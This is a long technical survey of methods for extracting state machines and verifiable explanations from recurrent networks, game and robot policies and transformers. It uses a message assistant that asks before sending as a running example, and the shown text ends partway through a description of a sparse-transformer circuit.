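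This could give a readable two-state machine for an assistant that asks before any payment of 100 or more. But if the assistant also paid exactly 250 without asking, the learner would notice only if somebody found that counterexample. Messages, unlike numbers, don't lie on a scale, so there is no obvious set of intervals for a message such as "fine, but not to Ben".

In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) also use intervals, but they learn from recorded runs and internal vectors instead of choosing questions. They tested recurrent networks on seven artificial languages of real numbers, such as sequences in which every number lies between 0 and 10. The automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on all the test data. The languages depend only on whether numbers are above or below zero and whether they are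 within 10 of it, so a few intervals capture all the relevant distinctions.

Their method includes a check that would help in choosing an assistant's alphabet. If two recorded runs have the same symbols but different outputs, the division into symbols is too coarse, and the researcher has to try a finer one. Applied to message logs, the same check could show that an assistant treats "Sure" and "Sure, I suppose" differently. It can't detect differences between wordings that don't appear in the logs.

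Other work aims more at producing a useful automaton than at describing a network. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract transducers by clustering a recurrent network's vectors into states. Transducers are automata that rewrite one string as another, such as "run" as "runs". On real data, the extracted transducers matched hand-written ones for Cebuano and Tajik, getting 86.5 and 93.8 percent of word forms right. For Tagalog, the extracted transducer got 38.3 percent right, compared with 77.8 percent for the hand-written one. An expert needs about forty hours to write such a transducer, so even a moderately good automatic one may be worth having.

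Ginn and colleagues changed how they trained the network so that its vectors separated more cleanly into states. Developers who wanted an extractable behaviour could train an assistant the same way. However, the scores compare the transducers' output with correct word forms, not with the network's own output, so they don't measure how faithful the transducers are to the network.

Unreliable answers cause a different problem, because a single unusual answer can create a state that doesn't exist. Suppose an assistant gives its usual response in 98 percent of trials, and each of the 21 cells in the L* table comes from one trial. If the exceptions are independent, the chance of at least one unusual entry is about 35 percent. Three trials per cell with a majority vote reduce it to about 2.5 percent, but the vote also removes the exceptions from the description. If the exceptions are unapproved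 sends, the machine will look safe even though one send in fifty goes out without approval.

Repeating a question doesn't help if it always gets the same wrong answer. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, study this case, using language models as fallible teachers of an automaton that a person has in mind. Their algorithm tries many continuations after each of two histories and treats the histories as different states only if the answers differ more often than the estimated error rate would explain. In extraction, such errors can come from the program that sorts the network's replies into symbols, though not from the network's own answers about its behaviour. The program might record "I'll hold on to this for now" as "drop" every time.

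Chen and colleagues report large savings in membership queries. But they prove that the algorithm reaches the right automaton only if it has a perfect equivalence oracle, which, again, a researcher with a neural network doesn't have.

### Language models as questioners

Language models can plan and interpret text, so they might be able to replace L*. Menaged and colleagues tested this with six models. They generated 80 hidden DFAs over a two-letter alphabet, with two to nine states, and gave each model one tool for membership queries and another for equivalence queries. Each model could make at most twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT needed for the same automaton.

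Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, identified 85 percent of the automata with four or five states. No model identified more than 25 percent of those with eight or nine states, whereas L* and TTT identified all of them. Models without a reasoning mode failed on every automaton with four or more states. The models tested were available by June 2026, and later ones may do better.

Menaged and colleagues also looked at why runs failed. They gave the answers each model had collected to older programs that learn from a fixed set of examples. If one of those programs could find the automaton, the answers held enough information and the fault lay in the model's inference; if none could, the fault lay in its choice of queries. All six models had failures of both kinds. They also made redundant queries as the record grew longer. After about 60 steps, the answers to around a fifth of even the most consistent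 model's queries could have been worked out from earlier ones.

Gemini succeeded partly because the setting was artificial. In one example, the hidden automaton accepts any word that contains a "b". Gemini proposed "no words" and got a counterexample, proposed "all words" and got another, and then guessed the rule. That took three queries, compared with six for L*, but all three were equivalence queries. In 92.5 percent of the tasks, Gemini used more equivalence queries than the automaton had states, which is the maximum for the classic algorithms. This strategy would be slow with a real network, where each equivalence query requires a long search.

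An agent that can run code can simply call an L* program. A language model might be more useful for the steps that L* leaves open, such as writing varied messages that all mean "request" and sorting the assistant's replies into symbols. Menaged and colleagues did not test this, and any mistakes in those steps would be the persistent kind that Chen and colleagues describe.

### How large an exact automaton can be

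Even with perfect questioning, the automaton could be too large to write down. If a recurrent network's state vector has D numbers of k bits each, there are 2^(kD) possible vectors, so an automaton needs at most that many states to reproduce the network exactly. With 32 numbers of 32 bits each, the maximum is 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. An exact automaton can have far fewer states, sometimes only three or four, because many vectors may never occur or may lead to the same future outputs.

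Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that some transformers are far smaller than any equivalent automaton. In their model, each position in a string takes information from exactly one other position, the one that scores best under a rule in the transformer. The size of some of these transformers grows only polynomially with a number n, while the smallest equivalent automaton has at least on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states. This is about four billion for n = 5 and about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

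The proof uses a transformer that accepts only very long words. Take words made of numbered blocks, such as

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # … # 1111 b #.

At each #, the transformer looks up the previous # and checks that the binary number has gone up by one. The transformer needs only a few more parts for each extra binary digit, but each extra digit doubles the length of the shortest acceptable word. Bergsträßer and colleagues then place many such rows one after another, and at each block the transformer also looks up the block with the same number in the previous row. This lets the rows record the successive steps of a second counter, which has 2ⁿ digits. Counting to the end takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps, and the transformer rejects any word that stops earlier.

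A finite automaton whose shortest accepted word is this long needs about as many states as the word has letters. If the word were longer than the number of states, the automaton would visit some state twice while reading it. Cutting out the part between the two visits would leave a shorter word that the automaton also accepts, which is a contradiction.

A similar gap exists between transformers and recurrent networks. For some transformers, any exactly equivalent recurrent network is exponentially larger, so small stand-ins like those Zhang and colleagues trained could not reproduce them completely. The gap concerns only size, since recurrent networks with fixed precision can recognise every regular language, while transformers with fixed precision can recognise only some of them.

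Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that deciding whether two transformers in their model accept the same words is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in less than doubly exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether a transformer accepts any word is just as hard. For DFAs, both problems can be solved in polynomial time.

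The result also applies to written requirements, because a formula in temporal logic converts quickly into an equivalent transformer. A single algorithm could therefore decide whether a fixed-precision transformer of this kind matches a formula exactly, but it might never finish in practice. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for transformers with ordinary softmax attention if their precision is finite but has no upper limit, which means no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

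These theorems rule out a general method that extracts a small exact automaton from every transformer in their model, or checks one quickly. They do not show that any existing assistant needs a huge automaton. Real transformers usually combine information from many positions instead of looking up one, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct such transformers are at fixed precision. They prove that the extreme transformers exist but not that training produces them, and they describe the evidence on whether it can as mixed.

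### When a few states may be enough

One reply is that the automaton only has to describe a single behaviour, not everything a transformer does. Asking before sending involves three inputs and no large counter, so two states may be enough. Bergsträßer and colleagues themselves suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters and are therefore easier to verify. Ginn and colleagues cite a proof that gives the reply some further theoretical support. Casey (1996) showed that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to correspond to the automaton for that language.

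If the tester knew that the network's behaviour over this alphabet needs at most n states, a finite set of tests would settle the equivalence question. The proof groups the states of both machines, placing states together when no word of a given length can tell them apart. If allowing one more symbol splits no group, longer words won't split any either. With at most 2 + n states in total, there can be at most n + 1 splits, so if the machines differ, they differ on some word of at most n + 1 symbols. For n = 10, there are 177,147 words of length 11, and for n = 20, there are about ten billion words of length 21.

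The bound is therefore valuable, but a tester cannot infer it from the simplicity of the intended rule, because the flawed assistant follows the same rule until the tenth request. If the flaw came at the fifty-first request, the network would need 51 states, and a tester who had assumed at most 20 would accept the wrong machine.

The reply also assumes that nothing outside the alphabet affects the behaviour. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues and of Slimi and colleagues, each network had learned a single language, and its input contained only symbols from that language's alphabet. A message assistant also reads attachments, earlier conversations and remarks about the weather. If it stops asking questions once the user says they are in a hurry, that remark must become a symbol too, or the assistant will seem to behave inconsistently. Each added symbol enlarges the set of possible words.

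Varying the wording also increases the number of conversations to try. The figure of 59,049 conversations of ten symbols assumes one wording for each symbol. With five wordings for each, there are about 577 billion.

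## Game and robot controllers reduced to state machines

Choosing an alphabet for the message assistant is hard because wording varies, and it is harder for a network that plays a video game because its input is a picture. In 2018, three researchers built the alphabet from a network's internal values.

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) trained recurrent networks to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the network's weights to favour those that raise the score. A network trained to choose actions is called a policy. At each step, the network reduces an 80-by-80 greyscale image to a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to update its memory, a vector of 32 numbers that determines the action.

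### Inserting a quantising layer

The method of Koul and colleagues is white-box extraction and has six steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its features and memory vectors.
2. Train two small networks, one on the features and one on the memory vectors. Each squeezes its vector through a row of units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then tries to rebuild the original vector.
3. Insert both networks into the policy. Everything the policy sees or remembers now has to pass through three-valued units.
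4. If the policy plays worse, train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it again. Each pattern of the memory units is a state, each pattern of the feature units is an observation symbol, and the recorded steps fill in a transition table.
6. Minimise the machine by merging states that it does not need to keep apart, and observations that have the same effect.

Before rounding, each unit computes

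φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x).

This curve is flat at zero, which makes the middle value easier to learn than with plain tanh. Sixty-four memory units allow 3⁶⁴ possible states (about 3 × 10³⁰), but the Atari policies visited at most a few thousand.

The discrete units here are part of the policy, whereas an automaton extracted with L* is separate from the network it describes. A researcher can therefore run the altered policy in the game and measure how far its score drops.

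Koul and colleagues first tried the method on artificial tasks for which the smallest correct state machine was known. One task needed only the current observation, one needed only a count of the steps, and one needed both. They tried four combinations of layer sizes on each task, and the method found the correct machine in 11 of the 12 cases. The result could depend heavily on layer size. When the task was to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, 16 memory units gave the correct four states, but 8 units gave 115.

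### The Atari machines

The table shows the results with 64 memory units and 100 feature units. Each pair of numbers gives states and observation symbols.

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | Before minimising | After minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380, 374 | 4, 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49, 1 | 33, 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173, 1,167 | 13, 79 |
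| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898, 1,874 | 8, 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495, 1,502 | 8, 29 |

With other layer sizes, Pong needed only three states, one for each action, and as few as ten observation symbols. A machine this small could play a perfect game from images, which was surprising at the time.

The losses in the last two games came from rare moments. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The quantised policy did not press it and ran out of time, because the small networks reconstructed that rare situation poorly. An extracted description of an assistant could fail in the same way, since situations in which the assistant might send without asking may also be rare.

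Koul and colleagues also used the machines to examine how each policy used its memory. In Pong, each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the machine needed no memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines had only one observation symbol, so they were open-loop controllers, meaning their actions did not depend on the screen. The Freeway policy moved up at every step, while the Bowling policy made a series of opening moves and then repeated a loop. The other three machines used both memory and observations. Koul and colleagues left the meaning of the states and symbols for later work.

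### What minimisation had hidden

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained new policies and found it hard to learn anything more from the minimised machines. In a Pong machine, screens that looked quite different to a person led to the same state. In Ms. Pac-Man, the transitions out of one state covered early screens full of rewards, late screens with few left, and screens with and without a ghost nearby.

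Minimisation preserves the machine's logic without regard to meaning, and gaps in the table probably make this worse. The first Pong machine had 380 states and 374 observations, so a game fills only a small fraction of its table's 142,120 cells. Both groups used an algorithm designed for incomplete tables, which can merge two states if no recorded entry distinguishes them. The merged machine's behaviour in unrecorded situations then comes partly from the algorithm rather than the network.

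The scores Danesh and colleagues report fit this explanation. Minimising never changed the score in the deterministic Atari games, where the same actions always produce the same screens. In a simulated moon landing, which varies from run to run, minimising lowered the score from 180 to 165 with one pair of layer sizes and from 205 to 147 with another. Some of the drop may be chance, but a machine equivalent to the original should score equally well on average.

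Danesh and colleagues therefore kept the large machines and simplified only their diagrams. They drew an unbranched series of states as a single arrow, merged parallel arrows, and unrolled loops that the policy passed through only once. The remaining states were decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. The large Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points.

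They then compared pairs of screens that led to different branches. Let f be the value of one feature unit before rounding, and o₁ and o₂ the two screens. Their method gives each pixel i a share Sᵢ of the difference, so that

Σ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂).

The pixels with the largest shares did most to separate the two branches. In Pong, the ball started in a very slightly different place in even and odd rounds, and the policy had learned a different routine for each. The two screens were almost identical, and the pixels with the largest shares lay around the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could be mistaken for a sign of sensible play.

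To test whether such a choice mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most used branch instead. If the score held up, they left the removed branch out. The table gives the results with the larger layers.

| Task | Decision points before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5, 0 | 60, 60 |
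| Boxing | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |
| Breakout | 5, 0 | 404, 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34, 0 | 3,060, 3,080 |
| Pong | 2, 0 | 21, 21 |
| Seaquest | 18, 0 | 2,580, 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35, 0 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 7, 2 | 500, 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 79, 2 | −77.1, −79.9 |
| Landing on the moon | 249, 230 | 204.9, 197.3 |

All seven Atari policies could play without screen input with no loss of performance. The same was true of stronger policies produced by a second training method. Danesh and colleagues compare such a policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number, which affects the choice but doesn't improve the trip.

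Pruning shows only that reactions to the screen weren't needed for the score. Most of the original policies did react to it, and a pruned machine may act differently from the network it came from.

The 2018 Pong machine needed no memory, while the later machines needed only memory. They came from different networks, but both descriptions could fit a single network. In a deterministic game, the screen and the number of steps passed determine each other, so a policy that follows the screen and one that follows a memorised sequence produce identical traces. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the screen or the memory while keeping the other fixed, which is a causal test of the network's internal states.

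Danesh and colleagues also tried the method on Atari games with added randomness, where it worked less well. When a policy played the same game several times, most states occurred in only one of the runs. Quantisation may have failed, or the network may have stored many fixed sequences and matched each new situation to the nearest one. In the second case, a monolithic network would be working much like a case-based reasoner, and there might be no small state machine to find.

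### Accurate machines with unexplained symbols

The pole-balancing machine was much easier to understand. It has one decision point for pushing left and one for pushing right, and it switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold, which is a sensible way to slow the pole down. It is readable partly because its inputs were already named quantities, such as the pole's angle and velocity. The Pong machine's symbols were patterns of −1, 0 and 1 computed from pixels, whose meaning a person could only guess from example screens.

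Suppose the quantising method produced a two-state machine for the message assistant, with inputs labelled 4, 7 and 9. The outputs would still have names, so a checker could prove that the machine never sends twice without asking in between. But the most important property is that a yes comes before every send. Even if the machine predicted every response correctly, the checker could not verify this until someone had shown that symbol 7 means "yes" and covers nothing else, such as a "yes" inside a forwarded email.

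This is less of a problem if the task comes with its own list of observations. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) quantises a policy's memory and builds a controller from the resulting states and the task's observations. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) also uses a quantising layer to turn the memory of small networks into a finite set of states. The states of such a controller are still unexplained, but one can at least state a requirement about its inputs and outputs.

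### An automaton learned from a robot's recordings

More recent work uses the automaton to control a robot. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, learn a Mealy machine from recordings of a robot arm's camera images, positions and movements. Nobody labels the stages of the task. The method, called ENAP, works as follows:

1. A vision network turns each image and arm position into a vector. A clustering program groups similar vectors and decides how many groups there are, and each group becomes an input symbol.
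2. A recurrent network condenses the symbols and movements so far into another vector. Two histories count as the same state if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.
3. A modified version of L* builds the machine. It can't ask the robot anything, so it looks up what followed similar histories in the recordings. In place of an equivalence query, it checks whether the machine has a path that matches each test recording.
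4. Each transition stores the average movement recorded for it. A second network adds a correction based on the current image, so the final movement is the average plus the correction.
5. Training the correction also changes the vision network, so the program repeats the whole process with the new vectors.

The machine is probabilistic because the same state and input can lead to more than one next state. Pan and colleagues had about 400 recordings for each simulated task and about 25 for each real one. The table compares ENAP's success rate on each task with that of the best rival they report.

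| Task | ENAP (%) | Best rival (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg (simulated) | 63.2 | 53.1 |
| Stack two cubes (simulated) | 76.0 | 73.6 |
| Five steps in a fixed order (simulated) | 96.8 | 90.6 |
| Five steps with subgoals (simulated) | 28.2 | 21.9 |
| Stack Lego bricks (real) | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Sort coloured cans (real) | 94.1 | 76.5 |
| Move a clothes hanger (real) | 94.1 | 64.7 |

In the real-world tasks, ENAP used 23 million parameters, while the general-purpose robot model it was compared with used 3.4 billion. Each task probably had only 17 trials, since every real-world percentage is a multiple of one seventeenth, so ENAP's apparently large advantage is less certain. For the two five-step tasks, ENAP started from the internal vectors of an existing robot model and outperformed that model.

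Some of the state machines are easy to follow. In the Lego task, the robot has no force sensor and often misaligns the brick. The state machine has a loop at the aligning stage, in which the robot keeps adjusting until the camera image matches the symbol for insertion. When Pan and colleagues recorded six starting positions for the brick, the state machine had three branches, because similar positions shared one.

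A GPT model named the states, for example "Hold", after looking at representative examples from each group. Names are more helpful than numbers, but a name that suits a typical image may not suit every image in the group. The machine also depends on the vision network, and different vision networks produced different machines for the same task. Pan and colleagues accept this because they judge an abstraction by how well the robot performs with it. But for someone who wants to approve a behaviour, several different machines could be equally valid descriptions of the task.

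The machine and the correction network determine the movement together. When the robot grasps the brick, the machine allows several branches, and the correction network's movement decides which one follows. The formula also sets no limit on the correction, so a proof about the machine would not cover what the arm does. In a message assistant, the equivalent would be a machine that proposes "ask" and a network that can change it to "send".

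In one experiment that comes closer to extraction, Pan and colleagues built ENAP on the vision network of a simulated controller that already did the tasks well. In cube-stacking trials, the controller succeeded 98.3 percent of the time and ENAP 98.8 percent. In peg trials, the controller succeeded 86.7 percent of the time and ENAP 85.6 percent. The similar rates suggest that little useful information was lost, but the controller and ENAP could still succeed by different movements.

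### Proving what fixed a network's actions

In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) leave the network unchanged and prove statements about it. They extend sufficient reasons, which Barceló and colleagues studied for single decisions, to sequences of decisions. A sufficient reason over k steps is a set of features for each step, where the sets together guarantee all k actions.

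Let N be the network, and let s₁, …, sₖ be the situations in a recorded run, with actions a₁, …, aₖ. T is the transition relation, which lists the situations that can follow each situation and action. The sets E₁, …, Eₖ are an explanation if the following holds for every sequence x₁, …, xₖ that T permits:

if xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on the features in Eᵢ at every step i, then N(xᵢ) = aᵢ at every step i.

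The transition relation can make explanations much shorter. Suppose one feature determines the action and keeps its value from step to step. Fixing it at the first step also fixes it at the second, so the set of features to fix at the second step can be empty.

A program called a verifier checks a proposed explanation by searching for a permitted sequence that agrees with the fixed features but leads to a different action. If it proves that there is none, the explanation is valid. Verifying a network is NP-complete even for a single step. For k steps, the obvious approach joins k copies of the network into one, so the time can grow exponentially with k.

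Bassan and colleagues avoid most of this computation. Their program starts with every feature fixed, frees as many as it can at step one, then does the same at step two, and so on. The later steps are still fully fixed, so only the current action can be the first to change, and each check needs just one copy of the network. The resulting explanation is minimal in that none of its remaining features can be freed, but a different explanation may be smaller.

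To find the smallest explanation, the method searches for contrastive sets, which are sets of features that can change an action when altered. An explanation has to fix at least one feature from each contrastive set, since otherwise altering that set could still change the action. The smallest explanation is the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive set.

The tests used two kinds of small navigation agent. One moves around a grid, with eight inputs and four actions, and the other steers a TurtleBot robot, with nine inputs and three actions. Runs lasted up to 14 steps on the grid and up to eight with the robot. On the grid, finding a minimal explanation took about five minutes on average with joined copies and about one second with the step-by-step method. For the smallest explanation, joined copies finished within the time limit in 30 percent of cases,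 while the method based on contrastive sets finished in 99.7 percent, taking 39 seconds on average.

In one eight-step run on the grid, five of the 64 input values were enough to guarantee the whole path. These values described part of the agent's starting location and one sensor reading at the sixth step. Explaining each step separately was also fast, but the explanations were on average five times as large as the smallest ones because this method did not account for how one step limits the next.

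This kind of proof could expose a fault in the message assistant. Suppose the user enters a request, the assistant asks for confirmation, the user enters a yes, and the assistant sends the message. If a valid explanation contains the request but not the yes, the assistant would have sent the message whatever the second input had been. If a minimal explanation includes the yes, some other input would have changed an action, but the assistant might still send the message after a remark about the weather.

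The proofs apply to the network itself, not to a machine extracted from it. But each proof covers only one recorded run, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the transition relation, which for an assistant would have to describe what users can do next. Bassan and colleagues say the main remaining task is to handle larger systems, and their method's worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of steps. With text, if the words outside an explanation may take any value, most of the sequences the verifier considers will be nonsense, and an explanation may need many extra words to rule them out.

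### Reasons over endless runs

*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) defines similar explanations for infinite runs of Mealy machines. The effect to be explained is a temporal logic formula that holds on a given run. A sufficient reason is a set of input events from that run, such as "user 1 makes a request at step 0", that guarantees the effect however the other inputs change.

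Their example is a biased machine that shares a resource between two users. It grants every request from user 1, and once user 1 has made a request, it never grants another from user 2. In a run where both users make requests at every step, user 2 never gets access. User 1's request at step 0 is a minimal sufficient reason for this.

A reason can also be a temporal property. In the same run, user 1 eventually gets access, and any of user 1's requests would have been enough, so the most general reason is "user 1 makes a request at some point". Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that there is always exactly one most general temporal reason. A contrastive explanation is a run as close as possible to the original in which the effect fails. Here, it is a run in which user 1 never makes a request.

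Applied to the two-state message assistant, the definition gives a readable rule. For the effect "the assistant eventually sends", the most general reason is

◇(request ∧ ○(¬no U yes)),

where ◇ means "at some point", ○ "from the next step" and U "until". At some point the user makes a request, and a yes then arrives before any no. Unlike the explanations of Bassan and colleagues, this covers every run of the machine that leads to a send.

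Checking such reasons is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking temporal-logic requirements is equally hard in theory, but model checkers do it for many systems in practice. The method also needs a Mealy machine, which is a greater obstacle for neural networks. If the machine were extracted from a network, the rule would describe the network only as well as the machine does.

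## State machines read from the weights of small networks

A researcher can record all the internal values of a small enough network and try to read a state machine directly from them. The clearest example is a network that has to learn a task with only two states.

### How a network comes to have states

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied the streaming parity task, in which a network reads zeros and ones and outputs 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. A two-state machine does this by changing state at every 1 and keeping it at every 0. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network with one layer of 100 units on all sequences of up to ten symbols. The trained network also gave correct answers on longer sequences, up to 10,000 symbols, the longest they tested.

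Their extraction method is simple:

1. After each input sequence, they record the network's vector of internal values. Each vector is a state.
2. If two vectors are closer than a small threshold, they count as the same state.
3. To find the transitions, they feed the network one more symbol from each state and note which state it reaches.
4. They read each state's output from the network.

Koul and colleagues had to insert a quantising layer to get discrete states from their game-playing policies. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton at every stage of ordinary training and saw states form without such a layer. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence, which meant the network had memorised the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led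 to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the error fell on sequences of all lengths at the same time.

The merging is surprising because nothing in the training rewards it directly. Van Rossem and Saxe explain it by continuity. Suppose the network answers correctly after the sequence "1" but not yet after "100", which has the same parity. The output changes smoothly with the vector, so moving the second vector towards the first also moves its output towards the right answer. In a simplified model of two nearby vectors, they derive the squared distance d² that remains after training:

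d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B measures how much the correct outputs differ after the two sequences and all their continuations in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of those continuations. If the correct outputs always agree, B is zero, and the formula gives A when A is positive and zero when A is negative. Two states therefore merge only if the network never needs to tell them apart and has seen enough data. Small initial weights also help states merge. In the trained network, 103,460 pairs of vectors merged, and every pair agreed on all future outputs. The L* algorithm uses the same criterion to decide that two histories lead to the same state.

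For parity, the merged network gives correct outputs on longer input if the automaton is correct on all training sequences and each of its states can be reached in fewer than ten symbols. Each state then has a definite parity, because every training sequence that leads to it gets the same correct output. Each transition also updates the parity correctly, because the sequence with one more symbol is still in the training data. A longer sequence follows more of the same transitions, so its output is correct too.

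Van Rossem and Saxe say the required training length is the number of states in the task's own automaton, which is two for parity. That seems too short if the learned automaton has extra states that only longer sequences reach, as in the assistant that goes wrong at the tenth request. The argument also treats vectors within the threshold as identical, although a small difference between them could grow over many steps. Such growth is unlikely here, given the test on 10,000 symbols.

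The learned automaton had many more than two states, partly because short sequences tend not to merge. A standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to the two-state machine. The two machines behave identically because the learned automaton has a transition for every state and symbol, whereas minimisation caused trouble with the Atari policies because their transition tables had gaps. The reduced machine doesn't show how many separate internal states the network uses.

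### From a recurrent network to a Python program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) had already automated the step from internal states to readable code. Its program, MIPS, searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns a task perfectly, simplifies that network, finds discrete states in it and writes a Python program.

The simplification is necessary because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. If one network stores a vector h, another can store Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, with its other weights changed to compensate. Which version results from training is more or less random. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, MIPS produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483 when the simplification was left out. With it, the program stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them up.

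MIPS then looks for two kinds of structure in the recorded vectors. They may form tight clusters that stand for combinations of bits, or they may lie on a lattice h = Ak + b, where k is a list of whole numbers. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded vectors formed four clusters, which represent an output bit and a carry bit. From the transitions between clusters, MIPS found the rules

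- output = carry XOR c XOR d,
- next carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, and otherwise 0,

where c and d are the current digits and XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the usual method of adding column by column. Michaud and colleagues also proved with a verification tool that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers the program, while only tests connect the program to the network.

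MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and 13 of MIPS's successes were on tasks that it failed. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that the recurrent networks could not learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases the network had the answer and MIPS could not read it. Small changes to a task were often enough to defeat it:

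| Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|
| Parity of the last three bits | Parity of the last four bits |
| Running total modulo 3 | Running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| Addition in base 2 | Addition in bases 3 to 7 |
| Sum of the last seven numbers | Largest number so far |

Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons why extraction failed. Sometimes the network was close to being a state machine, but noise put a few wrong entries in the transition table. A program that looked for an exact fit then couldn't find the formula, though a person could still guess it. In other tasks, such as finding the more frequent of two digits, the network kept a continuous quantity instead of discrete states, so there was no small table to find.

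The ask-before-sending rule would be an easy case for MIPS because it needs only one bit of memory. But the network would have to receive the three input symbols ready-made and implement only this rule, and neither is true of a real assistant.

### Transformers that skip the intermediate states

A transformer does not update a vector symbol by symbol, and it can reach the right final state without going through the earlier states in order.

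Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models to follow a set of objects through a series of reshuffles. Three objects have six possible orders and five have 120, so the task corresponds to a state machine with six or 120 states. The models, from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, read 100 reshuffles and gave the order after each one. They learned one of two algorithms:

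- **Associative.** The first layer combines neighbouring reshuffles in pairs, the second combines pairs into fours, and so on. After layer l, an internal vector covers 2ˡ reshuffles, so seven layers are enough for 100. Going through the states one per layer would take 100 layers.
- **Parity-associative.** Every reshuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. The early layers work out whether the total is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. Later layers find the right one among the rest by a similar grouping.

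In the associative algorithm, an internal vector holds the combined effect of a stretch of reshuffles rather than the order of the objects at a given moment. The state machine therefore gives the correct outputs, but a researcher who looked inside the network for the machine's states in sequence would not find them.

Li and colleagues told the algorithms apart in two ways. In probing, they trained a simple linear classifier to read the current order, or its parity, from the vectors in each layer. In patching, they changed the first reshuffle, ran the model on this corrupted input, and replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the original run. With D as the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the corrupted one, they measured

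restoration = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_original − D_corrupted).

A value near 1 means that the replaced vectors carried the information that decides the answer. Each algorithm predicts a different pattern across layers and positions. No model showed the pattern for step-by-step tracking. Li and colleagues stress that a model using an algorithm must match its pattern, but that a match does not prove the model uses that algorithm.

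Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a model learned, and the algorithm affected how the model failed. Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences, then got worse abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others did. The others still got the parity right somewhat beyond the length at which they lost the exact order. The same state machine describes both kinds of model within the training range, but they make different mistakes outside it, so any claim that the machine is faithful to a model has to state the sequence lengths it covers.

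The message assistant's task is easier than reshuffling because the last input alone determines the state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks by the algebra of their updates. One of its classes contains tasks in which updates only write values, while the broadest contains every task that a finite automaton can do. The message assistant's task belongs in the first class, but parity does not, because a 1 reverses the current value. A transformer could follow the ask-before-sending rule by looking back at only the previous message. It might then store no "waiting" value, although its behaviour would match the two-state machine exactly.

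### Circuits small enough to draw

Li and colleagues tested algorithms they had thought of in advance. Researchers can also start from the network and look for a small circuit, meaning a set of its parts that is enough to produce one behaviour. In ordinary networks, circuits are usually large and tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by forcing most of the weights to be zero when they trained transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

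The researchers chose 20 tasks in which the model has to pick one of two continuations, such as whether to close a quoted string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons and similar small units) that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. These nodes and the edges between them, which are the non-zero weights, form a circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

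The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
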